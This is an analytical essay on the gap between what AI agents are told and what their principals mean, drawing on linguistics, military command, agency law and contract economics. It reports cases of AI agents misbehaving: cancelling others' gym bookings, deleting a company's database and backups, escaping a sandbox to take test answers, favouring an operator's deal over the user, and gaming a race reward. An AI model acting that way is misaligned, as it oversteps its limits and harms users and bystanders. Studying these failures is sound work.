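# The gap between what an AI agent is told and what its principal means, and whether it can be insured

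## What an instruction says and what the person giving it means

An AI agent is a computer system, usually a large language model connected to software tools, that carries out tasks by taking actions such as searching the web, buying things, editing files and sending messages. The person using it describes the task in ordinary language and leaves the steps to the system. The description never includes everything the person wants, because some conditions seem too obvious to mention and others the person hasn't thought of yet. The agent still has to act on this incomplete description, often with access to a company's mailbox and payment card.

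Armesto and Kolb's *Toward a Science of Intent* (April 2026), a conceptual paper by two executives of the software firm Taller Technologies, uses the example request "Rebook the trip because the vendor moved the meeting." A program could respond by searching for flights and picking one. To choose sensibly, though, somebody must first settle who is travelling, which booking "the trip" refers to, when the meeting now starts and how long before it the traveller should land. The request also doesn't specify the cabin class, the limit on the extra fare, whether the new route requires a visa, or who must approve a more expensive ticket. Armesto and Kolb add that the agent should use the current version of the company's travel policy and seat availability less than fifteen minutes old, conditions few travellers would think to state. In their worked answer, the agent may rebook on its own only within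 the country, in the same cabin and below a set fare increase, and must ask in all other cases.

An agent is a human or machine that does a task on behalf of a person or organisation, the principal. The specification is everything on record for the agent to follow: the prompt, standing rules, permissions, tests the result must pass, and any limits the principal has signed. Intent is what the principal wants done, including conditions they did not state. The intent gap is the difference between the specification and the intent. The term is already in use in software engineering. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) uses it for the distance between an informal request and the precise behaviour of a program, while *Mind the Intent Gap* (Tacheny, Mens and Mahmoudi, 2026) uses it for whatever a team has agreed on but not written down.

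The gap between what the principal says and what they mean comes from the briefing, so it exists before the agent acts. However wide the gap is, it causes no loss if the agent correctly guesses what the principal meant.

A request can also involve more than one principal. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the AI company Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, counts both the business that deploys the model and the user who talks to it as principals. In the rebooking case, the employer set the fare limit, and the traveller prefers a morning flight. An agent makes a mistake if it treats the traveller's preference as the employer's approval.

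### Four senses of "intent"

These definitions depend on the word "means", which has several senses. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, distinguished several things an AI system might follow, including a person's instructions, their expressed intentions, the preferences their behaviour reveals, and the preferences they would have if they were rational and informed. The field has not settled on one. According to *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), work on aligning AI with human wishes rarely addresses the difference between values and preferences explicitly, and desires and intentions also appear as possible goals. For a delegated task, it helps to start from the four listed from Gabriel and change the third, revealed preferences. Past behaviour is evidence of what someone wants, but an agent can also ask them, so the list should include "what the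 principal would say if asked".

Suppose a sales manager sends the rebooking request after a supplier has moved a Tuesday meeting to Thursday. Literally, the request is for some new booking to replace the old one, so a flight the following Monday would satisfy it.

She had something narrower in mind. She pictured herself taking her usual early flight and arriving on Thursday before the meeting, but she did not picture a fare.

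If the agent asked whether she would pay 180 dollars more for a direct flight, she would say no, and if it asked about the hotel, she would tell it to move that booking too. She had thought of neither when she wrote the request, and she might decide about the fare only on hearing the price. How much the agent learns by asking depends on its questions. Anthropic tells its models to respect "background desiderata", standards that a user might not mention even if asked to spell out their goals. Its example is a programmer who assumes the code will stay in the same programming language. Asking the programmer "Anything else I should know?" would probably not reveal that assumption.

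What she had in mind can also differ from what she would want if fully informed. Suppose the supplier has offered other customers a video call, and she would have cancelled the trip had she known. An agent that follows her informed preference therefore buys nothing, even though she had a ticket in mind.

Gabriel reports a relatively clear consensus among researchers against the literal reading, with King Midas as the standard warning. The informed reading has a different weakness, because in practice the agent decides what the person would think with better information. OpenAI addressed this problem in an October 2026 revision of its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* puts faithfulness to human intent first among five values. A passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*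 (2026) warns equally against purely literal obedience and against a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants. The model may raise facts that could change the user's mind, but it may not treat its forecast of the user's eventual decision as a decision already made. In one of the Spec's examples, described in Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*, an agent has twenty-four hours and a 4,000-dollar limit to arrange a business trip to London, and it must stay within both limits even where exceeding them would serve the user. OpenAI says its current models do not yet fully meet these aims, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*.

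"Intent" is therefore best placed in the middle of the four, as what the principal had in mind plus what they would answer to a fair question. In the rebooking request, the possible video call gives the agent a reason to write to the sales manager, but not permission to cancel her trip.

### Ambiguity and missingness

An instruction can fail to convey what a person means by stating a requirement that has several reasonable readings (ambiguity) or by leaving the requirement out (missingness). *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents on this distinction. It takes 48 tasks with complete instructions and adds six defective versions of each, in which the goal, the context or the constraints are either ambiguous or missing. One task asks for an exact count of the lines in a file. The version with an ambiguous goal asks for a suitable summary, and the version with a missing goal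 names the file without saying what to produce. The table below applies the scheme to the rebooking request, using illustrative wording.

| Part of the task | Complete | Ambiguous | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | "Change my flight so that I land two hours before the meeting" | "Sort out my travel for the new date" | "The vendor moved the meeting" |
| Context | Booking number and new meeting time | "The trip", when the traveller has two trips booked to the same vendor | No booking and no meeting time |
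| Constraint | "Same cabin, at most 200 dollars more, ask me before booking anything abroad" | "Keep the cost reasonable" | No word on cost, cabin or approval |

A careful reader can see that an ambiguous word like "reasonable" has no number attached and can ask for one. A missing requirement is harder to spot because nothing in the text points to it. Only someone who already knows how business travel works will notice that nobody has mentioned a visa. So an agent may be good at asking about unclear words and still miss an omission. How often current agents do this would have to be measured.

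### Failures of other kinds

Many failures in delegated work are not caused by an intent gap. If the manager writes that the meeting starts at two o'clock and the agent books a flight that lands at four, the briefing was adequate and the agent made an error. Armesto and Kolb call this "undersearch", meaning that the requirements are clear but the answer is wrong or weak. More computing time may fix undersearch, but an agent cannot learn which fare limit its principal had in mind by searching longer.

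Manipulation by a third party is a separate problem, because the trouble comes from a stranger's words rather than from what the principal left out. In a prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in material that the agent will read. Clubic relays an example from the Model Spec in which an agent, sent to apply the new security rules on a company's internal wiki, finds an order there to switch off two-factor authentication and give outside accounts administrator rights. Huang and colleagues also distinguish adversarial attacks from benign tasks that lack information.

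An agent may also understand the request and pursue something else. For example, an agent whose training rewarded completed bookings might buy an expensive ticket even though it correctly predicts that the traveller would object. A longer briefing would not prevent this. Mowshowitz points out that the earlier Model Spec listed misaligned goals and execution errors as separate sources of risk, while the new one has a single heading for failures originating with the model. He would rather keep them separate, and anyone who has to trace a loss to its cause should agree, since the remedies differ. But the cause can be hard to identify from outside, because the manager sees the same expensive ticket whether the agent misread a clear limit, never had one, or ignored it.

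### The Genie coefficient

In July 2026, the security technologist Bruce Schneier and the computer scientist Barath Raghavan proposed in *Why AI Needs a “Genie Coefficient”* to measure how badly agents handle unstated intent. They give the example of asking a friend for coffee. The friend pours a cup from the pot or buys one, and does not bring a bag of raw beans or snatch a cup from a stranger, although you ruled out neither. An AI agent given the same request might order a cup for delivery in three weeks or buy a coffee plantation, both of which count, in some sense, as getting coffee.

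Schneier and Raghavan distinguish two kinds of failure, named after figures from folklore. A "Dionysus" genie, after the god who granted Midas his wish, takes the words literally and delivers something the user never wanted. Asked to deal with spam calls, it changes the user's phone number. A "golem" genie reaches the right goal by unacceptable means. It might get the user onto a sold-out flight by breaking into the airline's booking database, or buy a concert ticket by posing as millions of customers in the online queue. A single botched task can be both. On the rebooking request, a Dionysus would move the trip to a date with no meeting, while a golem would get the manager to the meeting on time but invent a death in her family to avoid the change fee. Clubic reports that the Model Spec forbids almost exactly this in an example about a 150-dollar fee. Schneier and Raghavan exclude prompt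 injection and plain failure, such as giving second-quarter figures instead of third-quarter ones.

AI agents have already behaved like golems outside thought experiments. *AIs as Modern Genies* (Raghavan and Schneier, 2026) cites an agent that got its user into a full gym class by cancelling other people's reservations, and another that hit a problem during routine work and deleted a company's database and all its backups. Raghavan and Schneier's most prominent case fits less well. In July 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model, set to score as high as possible on a hacking test, broke out of its isolated environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get the answers. *Measuring the Tendency of AI Agents to Go Rogue* (Schneier and Raghavan, 2026) treats this as a genie taking its goal literally. But OpenAI had confined the model and denied it internet access,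 so the requirement to stay inside was hardly unstated. The model could just as easily have overridden a limit it had recognised.

The name "Genie coefficient" plays on the Gini coefficient, the economists' measure of inequality. It has no formula yet, but Schneier and Raghavan outline a family of tests in which each task contains a tempting misreading or a forbidden shortcut. Testers would score an agent on its worst behaviour and weight each failure by the harm it would do. They would also run the same model in different harnesses (the surrounding software that gives a model its tools and its freedom to act). Finally, they would check that the agent gets work done, since one that refuses everything or asks the user too many questions would otherwise score perfectly.

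The test, borrowed from law, is whether the system did what a reasonable person would have taken the request to mean. Human judges have to decide that. A major advantage of this standard is that outsiders can apply it without knowing what the principal was thinking, but for the same reason it misses part of the intent gap. If the sales manager refuses to change planes at a particular airport and has told nobody, an agent that books her through it has acted reasonably but hasn't done what she wanted.

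Schneier and Raghavan also conclude that the user should answer for the plain intent of a request, but that if an AI system goes against the request's reasonable meaning, the misbehaviour is the AI's. Chris Heinz, a reader commenting under the essay, objected that agents are known to be unreliable and that whoever chooses such a tool must answer for it. He put the failure rate at 10 to 15 per cent, without giving a source. A construction firm that builds a bridge from steel with that failure rate cannot plead that it never meant the bridge to fall. EHO Musings' *The Genie Problem* (2026), a blog reply, blames vague requests combined with too much authority, noting that nobody gives the friend who fetches coffee their bank login. It recommends having the agent propose a small change and wait for approval, and testing whether agents ask when they reach the limit of their authority. It concedes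 that the hard part is telling harmless decisions from consequential ones.

Heinz's argument is persuasive where the user knew the failure rate and had an alternative, but weaker against a traveller whose employer picked the agent. It still reveals a gap in the essay's position, because the people who lost their places in the gym class need someone to compensate them, and an AI agent has no money of its own. The user, the deploying company or the developer would have to pay, and whoever carries that risk may want to pass it on.

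That leaves two claims to test. The first is that some gap always remains. Raghavan and Schneier assert that human intentions "have never been fully specifiable". The coffee example shows only that ordinary requests are incomplete, not that they must be. Armesto and Kolb's detailed sample specification for the rebooking request gives the fare limit as 200, with no currency. This shows how omissions can survive an effort to remove them, but an editor could quickly fix this one, and perhaps better tools could fix the rest.

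The other claim is that an insurer could cover whatever gap remains for a premium, as it does fire and theft. That requires someone other than the principal to be able to recognise a loss when it happens. Lahiri observes that only the user can judge whether a software specification is correct. A claims adjuster would have to ask the sales manager, after the money was gone, what she would have said if the agent had asked her.

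## How human agents fill in what their briefing leaves out

Human assistants often get requests like "Rebook the trip because the vendor moved the meeting," and they usually book a sensible flight. They start from the same few words as an AI agent, so much of what they get right must come from sources outside the briefing. An AI agent may have only some of those sources.

### From words to intent

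In *Understanding Computers and Cognition* (1986), Terry Winograd and Fernando Flores imagine someone asking whether there is any water in the refrigerator. A second person says yes, and when the questioner can't find any, explains that it is in the cells of the eggplant. The answer was true but useless, because the questioner almost certainly wanted a drink. If they had been about to store something that moisture would ruin, the eggplant would have been worth mentioning and a sealed bottle of water would not. No definition of "water" gives the right answer in both cases. Winograd and Flores argue that the meaning depends on a background that speaker and listener share but seldom put into words.

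In "Logic and Conversation" (1975), the philosopher Paul Grice described how a listener uses that background. He proposed that people in conversation assume they are cooperating, so each expects the other to give as much information as the purpose requires, be truthful, stay relevant and be clear. In one of his examples, a driver standing by a stopped car says he is out of petrol, and a passer-by replies that there is a garage round the corner. The passer-by has only said where the garage is, but his reply would be irrelevant unless he thought it was open and had petrol to sell. He also knows that the driver can work this out, so the driver concludes that the passer-by meant it. Grice called this kind of unstated meaning an implicature.

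The same reasoning settles much of the rebooking request. The sales manager gave a reason that would be irrelevant unless the new trip was supposed to fit the new meeting. That rules out a flight the following Monday, although her words allow it. She also didn't mention changing cabin, and probably would have if she wanted a different one. But the listener can't infer a figure for the fare from her silence about it. Grice also pointed out that a speaker can cancel an implicature without contradiction, as when the passer-by adds that the garage is closed. So the listener has a well-founded guess, and the speaker can deny having meant it if the two later disagree.

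Human agents use professional custom to fill gaps that they can't fill by reasoning about language. Without being told, a corporate travel agent checks that the passport is valid, avoids very short connections and looks for the kind of fare the company normally buys. Customers needn't mention these things because they are standard practice in the trade. But customs differ between firms, and a new assistant may follow those of a previous employer.

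The assistant can ask about the rest. Asking takes a few seconds if the manager is at the next desk, but if she is on a plane, the last seat may be sold before she answers. The assistant also has to notice that there is something to ask, and partial understanding can make that harder. *Can Italians Understand Spanish?*, a paper in *Psychological Science*, tested how well native Italian speakers could judge their own understanding of what a speaker meant. They overestimated it more when they heard Spanish, which resembles Italian, than when they heard a distant variety of Chinese. An assistant who half knows the business may similarly overestimate their understanding and ask fewer questions than a complete newcomer would.

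Fear of blame also affects when people ask. An assistant who buys a 900-dollar ticket will have to explain it, so the price alone is a reason to check first, even if the assistant has no idea what the manager would prefer. The same fear can also make agents worse, because a nervous assistant may ask about everything, or follow the instruction to the letter because "I did what you told me" is a safe defence.

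### How well speakers judge their own clarity

A principal who could see where a briefing was unclear would fix it before sending it, but experiments suggest that people are bad at spotting what they have left unclear. Temple Law's *Brain Lessons* recounts the best-known experiment, which Elizabeth Newton ran in 1990 as a graduate student at Stanford. She asked participants to tap the rhythm of a well-known song on a table while another participant tried to name it. Listeners identified three of the 120 songs, or 2.5 per cent, but the tappers had predicted 50 per cent. The tappers heard the tune in their heads and made their predictions as if their listeners could hear it too. Tapping removes the melody and the words, so we can learn little about ordinary instructions from the low success rate. The more relevant finding is that the tappers overestimated that rate by a factor of twenty.

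Boaz Keysar and Anne Henly, psychologists at the University of Chicago, ran a test closer to ordinary speech in *Speakers' overestimation of their effectiveness* (2002). In each of 40 pairs, a speaker read 16 ambiguous sentences to a listener, trying to convey one particular meaning of each, and then judged whether the listener had understood it. Twelve sentences had ambiguous grammar, such as "Angela shot the man with the gun", where either Angela or the man might have the gun. The other four had an ambiguous word, such as "letter" in a sentence about a typist without her glasses. The researchers told the speakers beforehand that the sentences were ambiguous, but many still believed that their intonation had conveyed the meaning.

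Speakers in the experiment seem to have missed 46 per cent of the misunderstandings, and to have wrongly expected failure with 12 per cent of the sentences that listeners understood. This reverses the main result in the university's news report, *Researchers show people overestimate ability to effectively communicate ambiguous information* (Schonwlad), which is that speakers were wrong 46 per cent of the time when they thought they had been understood. The report's version can't be quite right, because listeners misunderstood only 39 per cent of the sentences overall and speakers seldom thought a successful message had failed. On the reversed reading, speakers expected to succeed with about 72 per cent of the sentences and actually succeeded with 61 per cent, a much smaller overestimate than Newton's.

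Listeners were as confident when they misunderstood the speaker as when they understood, so waiting for the agent to look puzzled is a poor safeguard. In a second experiment, observers who knew what the speaker meant listened to recordings of the exchanges, and they did not systematically overestimate how often the listener had understood. Keysar argues that the mental effort of speaking makes it hard for speakers to see how unclear their own words are. If so, a colleague who knows what the manager wants may be a better judge of how clear her briefing is than she is.

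All of these sentences were ambiguous, but none left out a requirement. The speakers were also warned, unlike someone who forgets to mention a visa. People are probably no better at noticing omissions than ambiguity, but Keysar and Henly didn't test that.

### Commander's intent

Armies have put unusual effort into this problem because officers often have to act on orders that no longer fit the situation, with no chance to ask for new ones. Under an approach called mission command, commanders tell subordinates the operation's purpose and intended end state, together known as the commander's intent, and leave them freedom over the method. If the plan breaks down, a subordinate can drop the assigned task and still pursue the purpose. IDA, a US defence research institute, gives the example of Admiral Nelson at Trafalgar, who wrote that a captain who could not see or understand his signals could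 not do very wrong by placing his ship alongside an enemy's.

The sales manager's statement of intent might read, "I need to be in the room on Thursday, rested, because the supplier is deciding whether to renew our contract." It is only slightly longer than her original request, and it settles questions she never considered. An assistant who finds the early flight full knows that flying in on Wednesday evening is better than arriving an hour late, and a higher fare is probably worth paying.

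Flexibility has drawbacks too. *Communication Of Intent in Military Command and Control Systems* (2000), by the army psychologist Lawrence Shattuck and the engineer David Woods, draws on earlier studies of other workplaces. In one, technicians worked on problems with the help of an expert system, a program that gives advice from stored rules, and the correct solution departed from the predetermined procedure in 78 per cent of cases. Research on nuclear power plants found that some operators kept following the rules after circumstances had changed, while others improvised without the knowledge to do it well. A looser briefing reduces the risk of the first error and raises the risk of the second. It also makes it harder to coordinate several agents, since each may adapt in a different direction.

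Shattuck and Woods then tested how well commanders communicated their intent in four active-duty US Army battalions, a study Shattuck describes further in *Communicating Intent and Imparting Presence*. Each battalion commander received a brigade order to defend a sector and prepare a counterattack, and had a week to write his own order, including a statement of intent. His four company commanders had another week to write theirs and brief them back to him. The researchers then wrote two surprise reports for each battalion. In one, the enemy had blocked the company's mission, but the company could still achieve the battalion's larger objective. In the other, the company had succeeded easily and had to decide what to do next. Each battalion commander said what he expected his subordinates to do. The company commanders, who hadn't heard this, thought aloud on video about their response. The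 battalion commander then watched the recordings and judged whether each decision matched his intent.

Four company commanders in each of four battalions responded to two reports, giving 32 decisions. The battalion commanders accepted 17 of them, or 53 per cent. Shattuck and Woods then removed six. In three, the company commander had made the expected choice only because he misread the information. In the other three, the decision differed substantially from what the battalion commander had said he wanted, but he accepted it because the company commander was "thinking along the right lines". That left 11 matches, or 34 per cent of all decisions.

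The lower figure is the better measure of how well the subordinates understood their commander's intent. But 53 per cent is more useful to a principal who wants to know how often delegation will go wrong, because a commander loses nothing when his subordinate does the right thing by luck, and he may be content with a good alternative to his own idea. Because the researchers designed the reports to break the plan, neither figure is a failure rate for ordinary orders. The sample is also small, at 32 decisions from four battalions. The result is still sobering, because these officers shared a profession, doctrine and vocabulary, and had two weeks to prepare. According to Shattuck and Woods, the statement of intent contained enough information to guide the response in each case.

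The officers who matched their commander's intent began by working out where friendly and enemy forces stood. They also referred to the statement of intent and recognised that they had to coordinate with neighbouring units. Those who missed the intent generally didn't refer to the statement. Some stuck to their assigned mission while a crisis in a neighbouring unit's area endangered the whole operation, and others would not act without more information. Sometimes a company commander and a battalion commander understood a doctrinal term differently; Shattuck's example is "delay". The company commanders had served under their battalion commanders for between one week and 21 months. Longer service didn't visibly improve the match, though with 16 officers only a large effect would have shown.

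### What the law expects of a human agent

Agency law has had to decide who pays when an agent misreads an instruction. In the United States, the standard summary of its rules is the American Law Institute's Restatement (Third) of Agency (2006). It defines agency as a relationship in which someone agrees to act on another's behalf and under the other's control. But it treats this control as incomplete, because "no agent is an automaton who mindlessly but perfectly executes commands" (quoted in Kolt 2026, *Governing AI Agents*).

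The agent must therefore interpret its instructions. As Kolt explains, the Restatement requires the agent to reasonably infer what the principal wants from the principal's words and conduct and the situation. Even when the wording is clear, the agent has to decide what to do at the moment of acting, when circumstances may have changed. Sometimes the agent must ask for clarification, although each question reduces the benefit of delegating. The principal may also leave an instruction vague on purpose, for example because the agent is better trained to make the decision when the time comes.

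In law, an agent's actual authority is what the principal has given the agent. It includes implied authority to do what the agent reasonably believes the task requires. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) gives the example of a document that has to go by overnight mail. If the principal names no courier, the agent may choose one. Suppose the principal allows $100 and wants the document delivered by 10 a.m. The agent may pay UPS $95 even if the postal service charges $75, because recent trouble with the mail makes that reasonable. An agent who spends $150 has exceeded that authority and may have to pay the extra $50 personally.

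Riedl and Desai compare actual authority to a specification in computer science. The comparison is loose, because actual authority includes implied authority, which covers some things the principal meant but never recorded.

Apparent authority depends on what an outsider can see. If a company gives someone the title of vice-president of operations and a matching business card, a supplier may assume that this person can sign a large contract. The company must then honour the contract, even if it never gave the person that authority. In the rebooking case, an airline that sells a ticket to the manager's usual assistant is not bound by a fare limit that nobody mentioned to it. The manager's firm has to pay, and can then try to recover the money from the assistant.

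These rules already divide losses from the intent gap between the principal and the agent. The agent bears the loss if its reading was unreasonable. Otherwise the principal does, so the manager bears the loss if she never mentioned that she dislikes a particular airport and the agent reasonably chose it. But the rules depend on the agent being someone who can be sued and has money.

Agency law also imposes a duty of loyalty, which fills many gaps in the agent's instructions. The agent must use any discretion for the principal's benefit, so the principal doesn't have to list every way the agent might profit at the principal's expense. If an agent is given $10,000 to buy 100 widgets and finds them for $9,000, the agent can't bill the full amount and keep the difference, even though no instruction forbade it.

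### How much of this applies to AI agents

AI agents can also receive incomplete briefings. In Kolt's example, a user tells an AI agent to turn 100,000 dollars into a million on a retail web platform within a few months. The instruction doesn't specify which platform to use, what to trade, which customers to approach or how to market to them, and a human hired for the job would face the same omissions. The problem can recur when an AI agent creates other agents to help it, because it has to brief them itself and probably knows less than the original principal about what the job is for.

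The legal rules don't carry over directly to AI agents, because the Restatement requires an agent to be a person or a body that can hold rights and obligations, such as a company, and software is neither. Courts may still apply the test of reasonable interpretation when they judge the firm that built or deployed an AI agent. Riedl and Desai expect agency law to guide questions of liability in online commerce.

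Shared experience is a more disputed difference between human and AI agents. An assistant who has worked in an office for a year has seen the manager come back exhausted from a late flight and complain about it. A language model has no such memories unless someone supplies them. But Riedl and Desai point out that its training text includes travel itineraries, product reviews and people's accounts of how they solved problems, and that later training in following instructions makes models better at inferring what a user left out of a request. Kolt notes that powerful language models cast doubt on an older objection, that computers don't know when you are joking or when you typed 1000 and meant 100. Any current model would understand the question about water in the refrigerator.

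This reply is strong where the missing requirement is common knowledge. A model has probably read more about visas and connecting flights than any human assistant. The reply is weaker for unwritten facts about one principal or one firm. But a new hire lacks those facts too, and an agent with access to the manager's mailbox may soon know more than the new hire does. Custom can also stop being a good guide. Riedl and Desai give the example of an agent sent to buy groceries, including eggs, just after an outbreak of bird flu. The agent would usually be expected to get the best price, but now it has to weigh an unusually high price against going without a staple. A human shopper might well call to ask. Kolt suggests training AI agents to be uncertain about their principal's goals, which would make them more likely to ask.

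Some AI agents may be more loyal than human agents. Kolt finds only limited, though growing, evidence that AI agents pursue their own interests, so they may lack the self-interest that agency law mainly guards against. But the company that runs the agent has its own interests. Riedl and Desai describe a shopping agent that finds the same item for $425 and $450, and buys the more expensive one because its operator has a deal with that seller. The user had set a limit of $500 and sees a successful purchase.

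An AI agent's lack of personal liability matters more, because liability makes a human agent careful beforehand and compensates the principal afterwards. Riedl and Desai note that human agents can face financial and even criminal penalties, while software can't. Training might make an AI agent careful too, by penalising the model for expensive guesses until it checks before making them. Kolt warns against encouraging care by giving AI agents money of their own to protect, since that would create the conflict of interest that agency law exists to control. Even a very careful AI agent can't compensate the principal, because it has no money, though the card issuer can often reverse a mistaken purchase.

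Reputation works in a similar way. A travel agent who strands a client may lose that client and several others, but the threat of a bad reputation doesn't by default affect what a model does. The model's maker does have a reputation to lose, and Kolt cites an argument that makers could train their systems with this in mind. But a maker will be slower to notice one manager's wasted trip than complaints that reach thousands of users.

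Human errors are also more varied. Kolt points out that a company can copy a single trained system many times and have it deal with billions of people. Suppose a thousand human assistants each have a 1 per cent chance, independently, of misreading a certain kind of request. On average ten will misread it, and the number will nearly always be between 4 and 16. If a thousand copies of one model share the same blind spot, there might instead be a 99 per cent chance that none misreads it and a 1 per cent chance that all do. The average is still ten, but an insurer would find the second case much harder to cover.

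Human agents don't err entirely independently, since assistants who trained at the same firm share some of its mistakes, as officers who relied on a common doctrine might. Copies of an AI model can also make different mistakes, because they receive different briefings and don't always respond identically. Still, a client who distrusts one travel agent's judgment can get a second opinion from another. Asking a second copy of the same model is less useful, because it may misunderstand the request in the same way.

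## Incomplete contracts and the cost of writing more down

The sales manager could spare her assistant, human or AI, a lot of guessing by writing a longer briefing. People drafting contracts face the same choice with far more at stake than a plane ticket. Even with lawyers' help, their agreements don't cover every circumstance. Economists call such agreements incomplete contracts, and much of their explanation for the gaps also applies to instructions for AI agents.

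### Why contracts leave things out

A one-line deal to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for 200 dollars is incomplete, even though it looks complete. As Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) point out in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, the parties don't mean that the seller must deliver after a hurricane has wiped out the crop, or that the buyer must pay for rotten peas. They may not have thought of hurricanes, or they may have decided that a clause wasn't worth the work of figuring out what should happen in each case and putting it into words.

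Parties leave other terms out of a contract because no court could enforce them. A fact is verifiable if someone can prove it to a third party, such as a court or a claims adjuster. Two business partners may both know that one of them has been lazy, but neither can prove it, so a clause requiring hard work achieves little. In the rebooking case, a third party could check "land by noon" against the ticket but could not verify "choose the flight I would have chosen."

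People also leave gaps on purpose. They may expect to know more later and plan to renegotiate, or to let a judge decide with better information than they have now. The sales manager might set no fare limit because she wants to see the prices first.

AI affects some of these reasons more than others. In *AI and the law*, Thompson (2024) expects AI to make drafting cheaper and to help lawyers spot gaps they would have missed. But he doubts that a technology for producing text will much reduce the cost of finding out what happened or of enforcing a right.

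### Who decides when the contract is silent

If a contract can't cover everything, somebody must decide the cases it leaves out. Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, called this power a residual right of control and argued that it belongs to whoever owns the asset. In their example, a publisher orders a fixed number of copies from a printer and later wants another print run, which the contract doesn't mention. The owner of the printing press decides whether to print it and can charge for agreeing.

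Oliver Hart, who developed the theory further with John Moore, uses the example of a power plant next to a coal mine in his Nobel lecture, *Incomplete Contracts and Control* (Hart 2017). The plant needs pure coal, but coal can have many impurities and the parties can't list them all in advance. Ten years later, ash turns out to be the problem. The mine may be within its rights to supply high-ash coal, and it can demand a high price for switching to low-ash coal because the plant would have to pay a lot to bring coal from elsewhere. The plant could avoid this by buying the mine, since the owner chooses which coal to dig. But the mine's manager would then need permission to try out her ideas, and would have less reason to come up with any. The best allocation of control rights therefore depends on whose decisions matter more.

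Some economists dispute that unverifiable facts must leave gaps in a contract. Hart describes a procedure by Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole that the parties could write into theirs. Suppose clean coal costs the mine 10 dollars a ton, which both sides know but neither can prove, and the mine's manager announces a cost of 14. The plant may challenge her by naming 10. She then pays a large fine to a third party and must choose whether to sell at 12, halfway between. If she sells, she has shown that she lied, because at a true cost of 14 she would lose money, and the plant collects the fine. If she refuses, the plant pays a fine itself. Since she can foresee this, she announces the true cost at the start. Hart accepts the logic but knows of no contract that uses such a mechanism, and he concludes that real parties aren't fully rational. The mechanism wouldn't help much with an intent gap, because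 it requires both sides to know the disputed fact. The agent doesn't know what its own manager would have said about the fare, and she may not know either.

An AI agent owns nothing, so the principal formally keeps the right to decide anything her instructions don't mention, but the agent may have bought the ticket before she knows there was anything to decide. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies an older distinction by Philippe Aghion and Tirole between formal authority, the right to decide, and real authority, which goes to whoever controls the information and takes the initiative. An agent that shows the manager three flights out of sixty has made most of the decision, even though she makes the final choice.

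The airline may also object to an agent using its website. *Delegation Rights* (2026) models a dispute over whether a platform may block an agent from operating a user's account. If the platform has an unconditional veto, users and agent developers invest too little in making delegation work. If users have an unconditional right to delegate, their agents may ignore the security problems and congestion they cause for others. The paper proposes protecting only agents that meet verifiable safety and accountability requirements.

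Assigning control often takes less work than writing more terms. "Ask me before you spend more than 200 dollars extra" covers a strike, a closed airport and a sudden rise in fares, even though the manager has thought of none of them. This instruction sets part of the agent's delegation envelope, the set of actions it may take without asking first. But it doesn't stop the agent from booking a cheap flight that lands her in a country where she needs a visa.

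### What delegation costs even when it works

In *Theory of the Firm* (1976), Jensen and Meckling divided the cost of delegating into three parts. Monitoring costs are what the principal spends to control the agent's behavior, whether by setting budget limits and operating rules or by checking the work. The time the manager spends writing a specification is therefore a monitoring cost. Bonding costs are what the agent spends to guarantee that it won't do certain harmful things, or that the principal will be compensated if it does. Residual loss is the value the principal still loses because the agent's decisions differ from the ones that would be best for her.

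Jensen and Meckling measure residual loss after both sides have chosen the best level of monitoring and bonding, so some loss can remain even when nobody has been careless, because preventing it would cost more than the loss itself. Their theory is about managers and shareholders, though, and there the loss usually arises because the manager wants something different from what the shareholders want, such as an easier life.

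Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026) argue in the book-length preprint *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* that residual loss remains even if an AI agent has no interests of its own. The principal can't write the objective down completely, so an agent told to resolve support tickets quickly may close them unresolved. The agent may also rely on information that the principal never sees and would have rejected. She sees the results but not the reasoning behind them, so she can't easily correct it. Companies use bonuses and stock options to align managers with shareholders, but these incentives can't help when the agent has no competing interest to overcome. The remaining options are human review and built-in limits on what the agent can do.

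The argument is right about the sales manager, who can't offer her software a commission, but it is less convincing for the companies behind the software. A vendor that earns money per completed booking will probably build a different agent from one that has to refund bad bookings, so payment terms still matter for vendors. Training also resembles incentive pay, because it rewards some behaviour and penalises the rest. But the developer has to specify the reward, and can leave things out of it too.

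Darapaneni and colleagues also offer a simple model of how much to review. Let *a* be the share of actions an agent takes without review, *c* the cost of reviewing one action, *h* the expected harm from an unreviewed action, and *β* a measure of how far errors spread from one action to the next. The expected cost per action is then

*T*(*a*) = *c*(1 − *a*) + *ha*(1 + *βa*).

If harm costs less than review (*h* < *c*) and errors spread, the cost is lowest when the agent acts alone for a share *a* = (*c* − *h*)/(2*βh*) of the time, if that is at most 1. With *β* at 1.5 and harm at 0.3 of the cost of a review, the agent should act alone 78 per cent of the time. The book describes this ratio as a third, which would give 67 per cent. If harm rises to 0.8 of the review cost, the share falls to 8 per cent. As the book acknowledges, nobody has measured *h* or *β* for a working agent, so these numbers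 only illustrate how sharply the right amount of review depends on the size of the harm.

Losses can also build up when agents delegate to other agents. If each handover loses 3 per cent of what remains of the principal's intent, five handovers lose about 14 per cent and ten lose about 26 per cent. This assumes no later agent recovers what an earlier one lost, which may be too pessimistic if they can all read the original request.

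### Reward functions as incomplete contracts

A reward function gives a numerical score to what an AI system does in each situation, and training pushes the system towards high scores. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare it to a contract with a human worker. Designers, like people drafting contracts, can't think of every circumstance, don't find every case worth specifying, and want some things they don't know how to put into a score. A system that OpenAI rewarded for points in a boat-racing video game learned to circle around the targets that gave points and never finished the race. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that errors of this kind are routine and largely unavoidable, so designers should plan for them, as economists plan for incomplete contracts.

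Their main example is a robot that learns to carry boxes across an empty room. In use, a vase of water stands in its path. The reward counts only boxes, so the robot knocks the vase over. Now suppose someone hires a human on the same terms, with a payment for each box and no mention of vases. She walks around the vase because she knows that she might otherwise have to pay for the damage, lose the job or get a bad name, and she would probably feel ashamed. Law and custom add an unwritten term to her contract against breaking vases. Both sides know this when they make the deal, which is why people can safely work under contracts with so many gaps.

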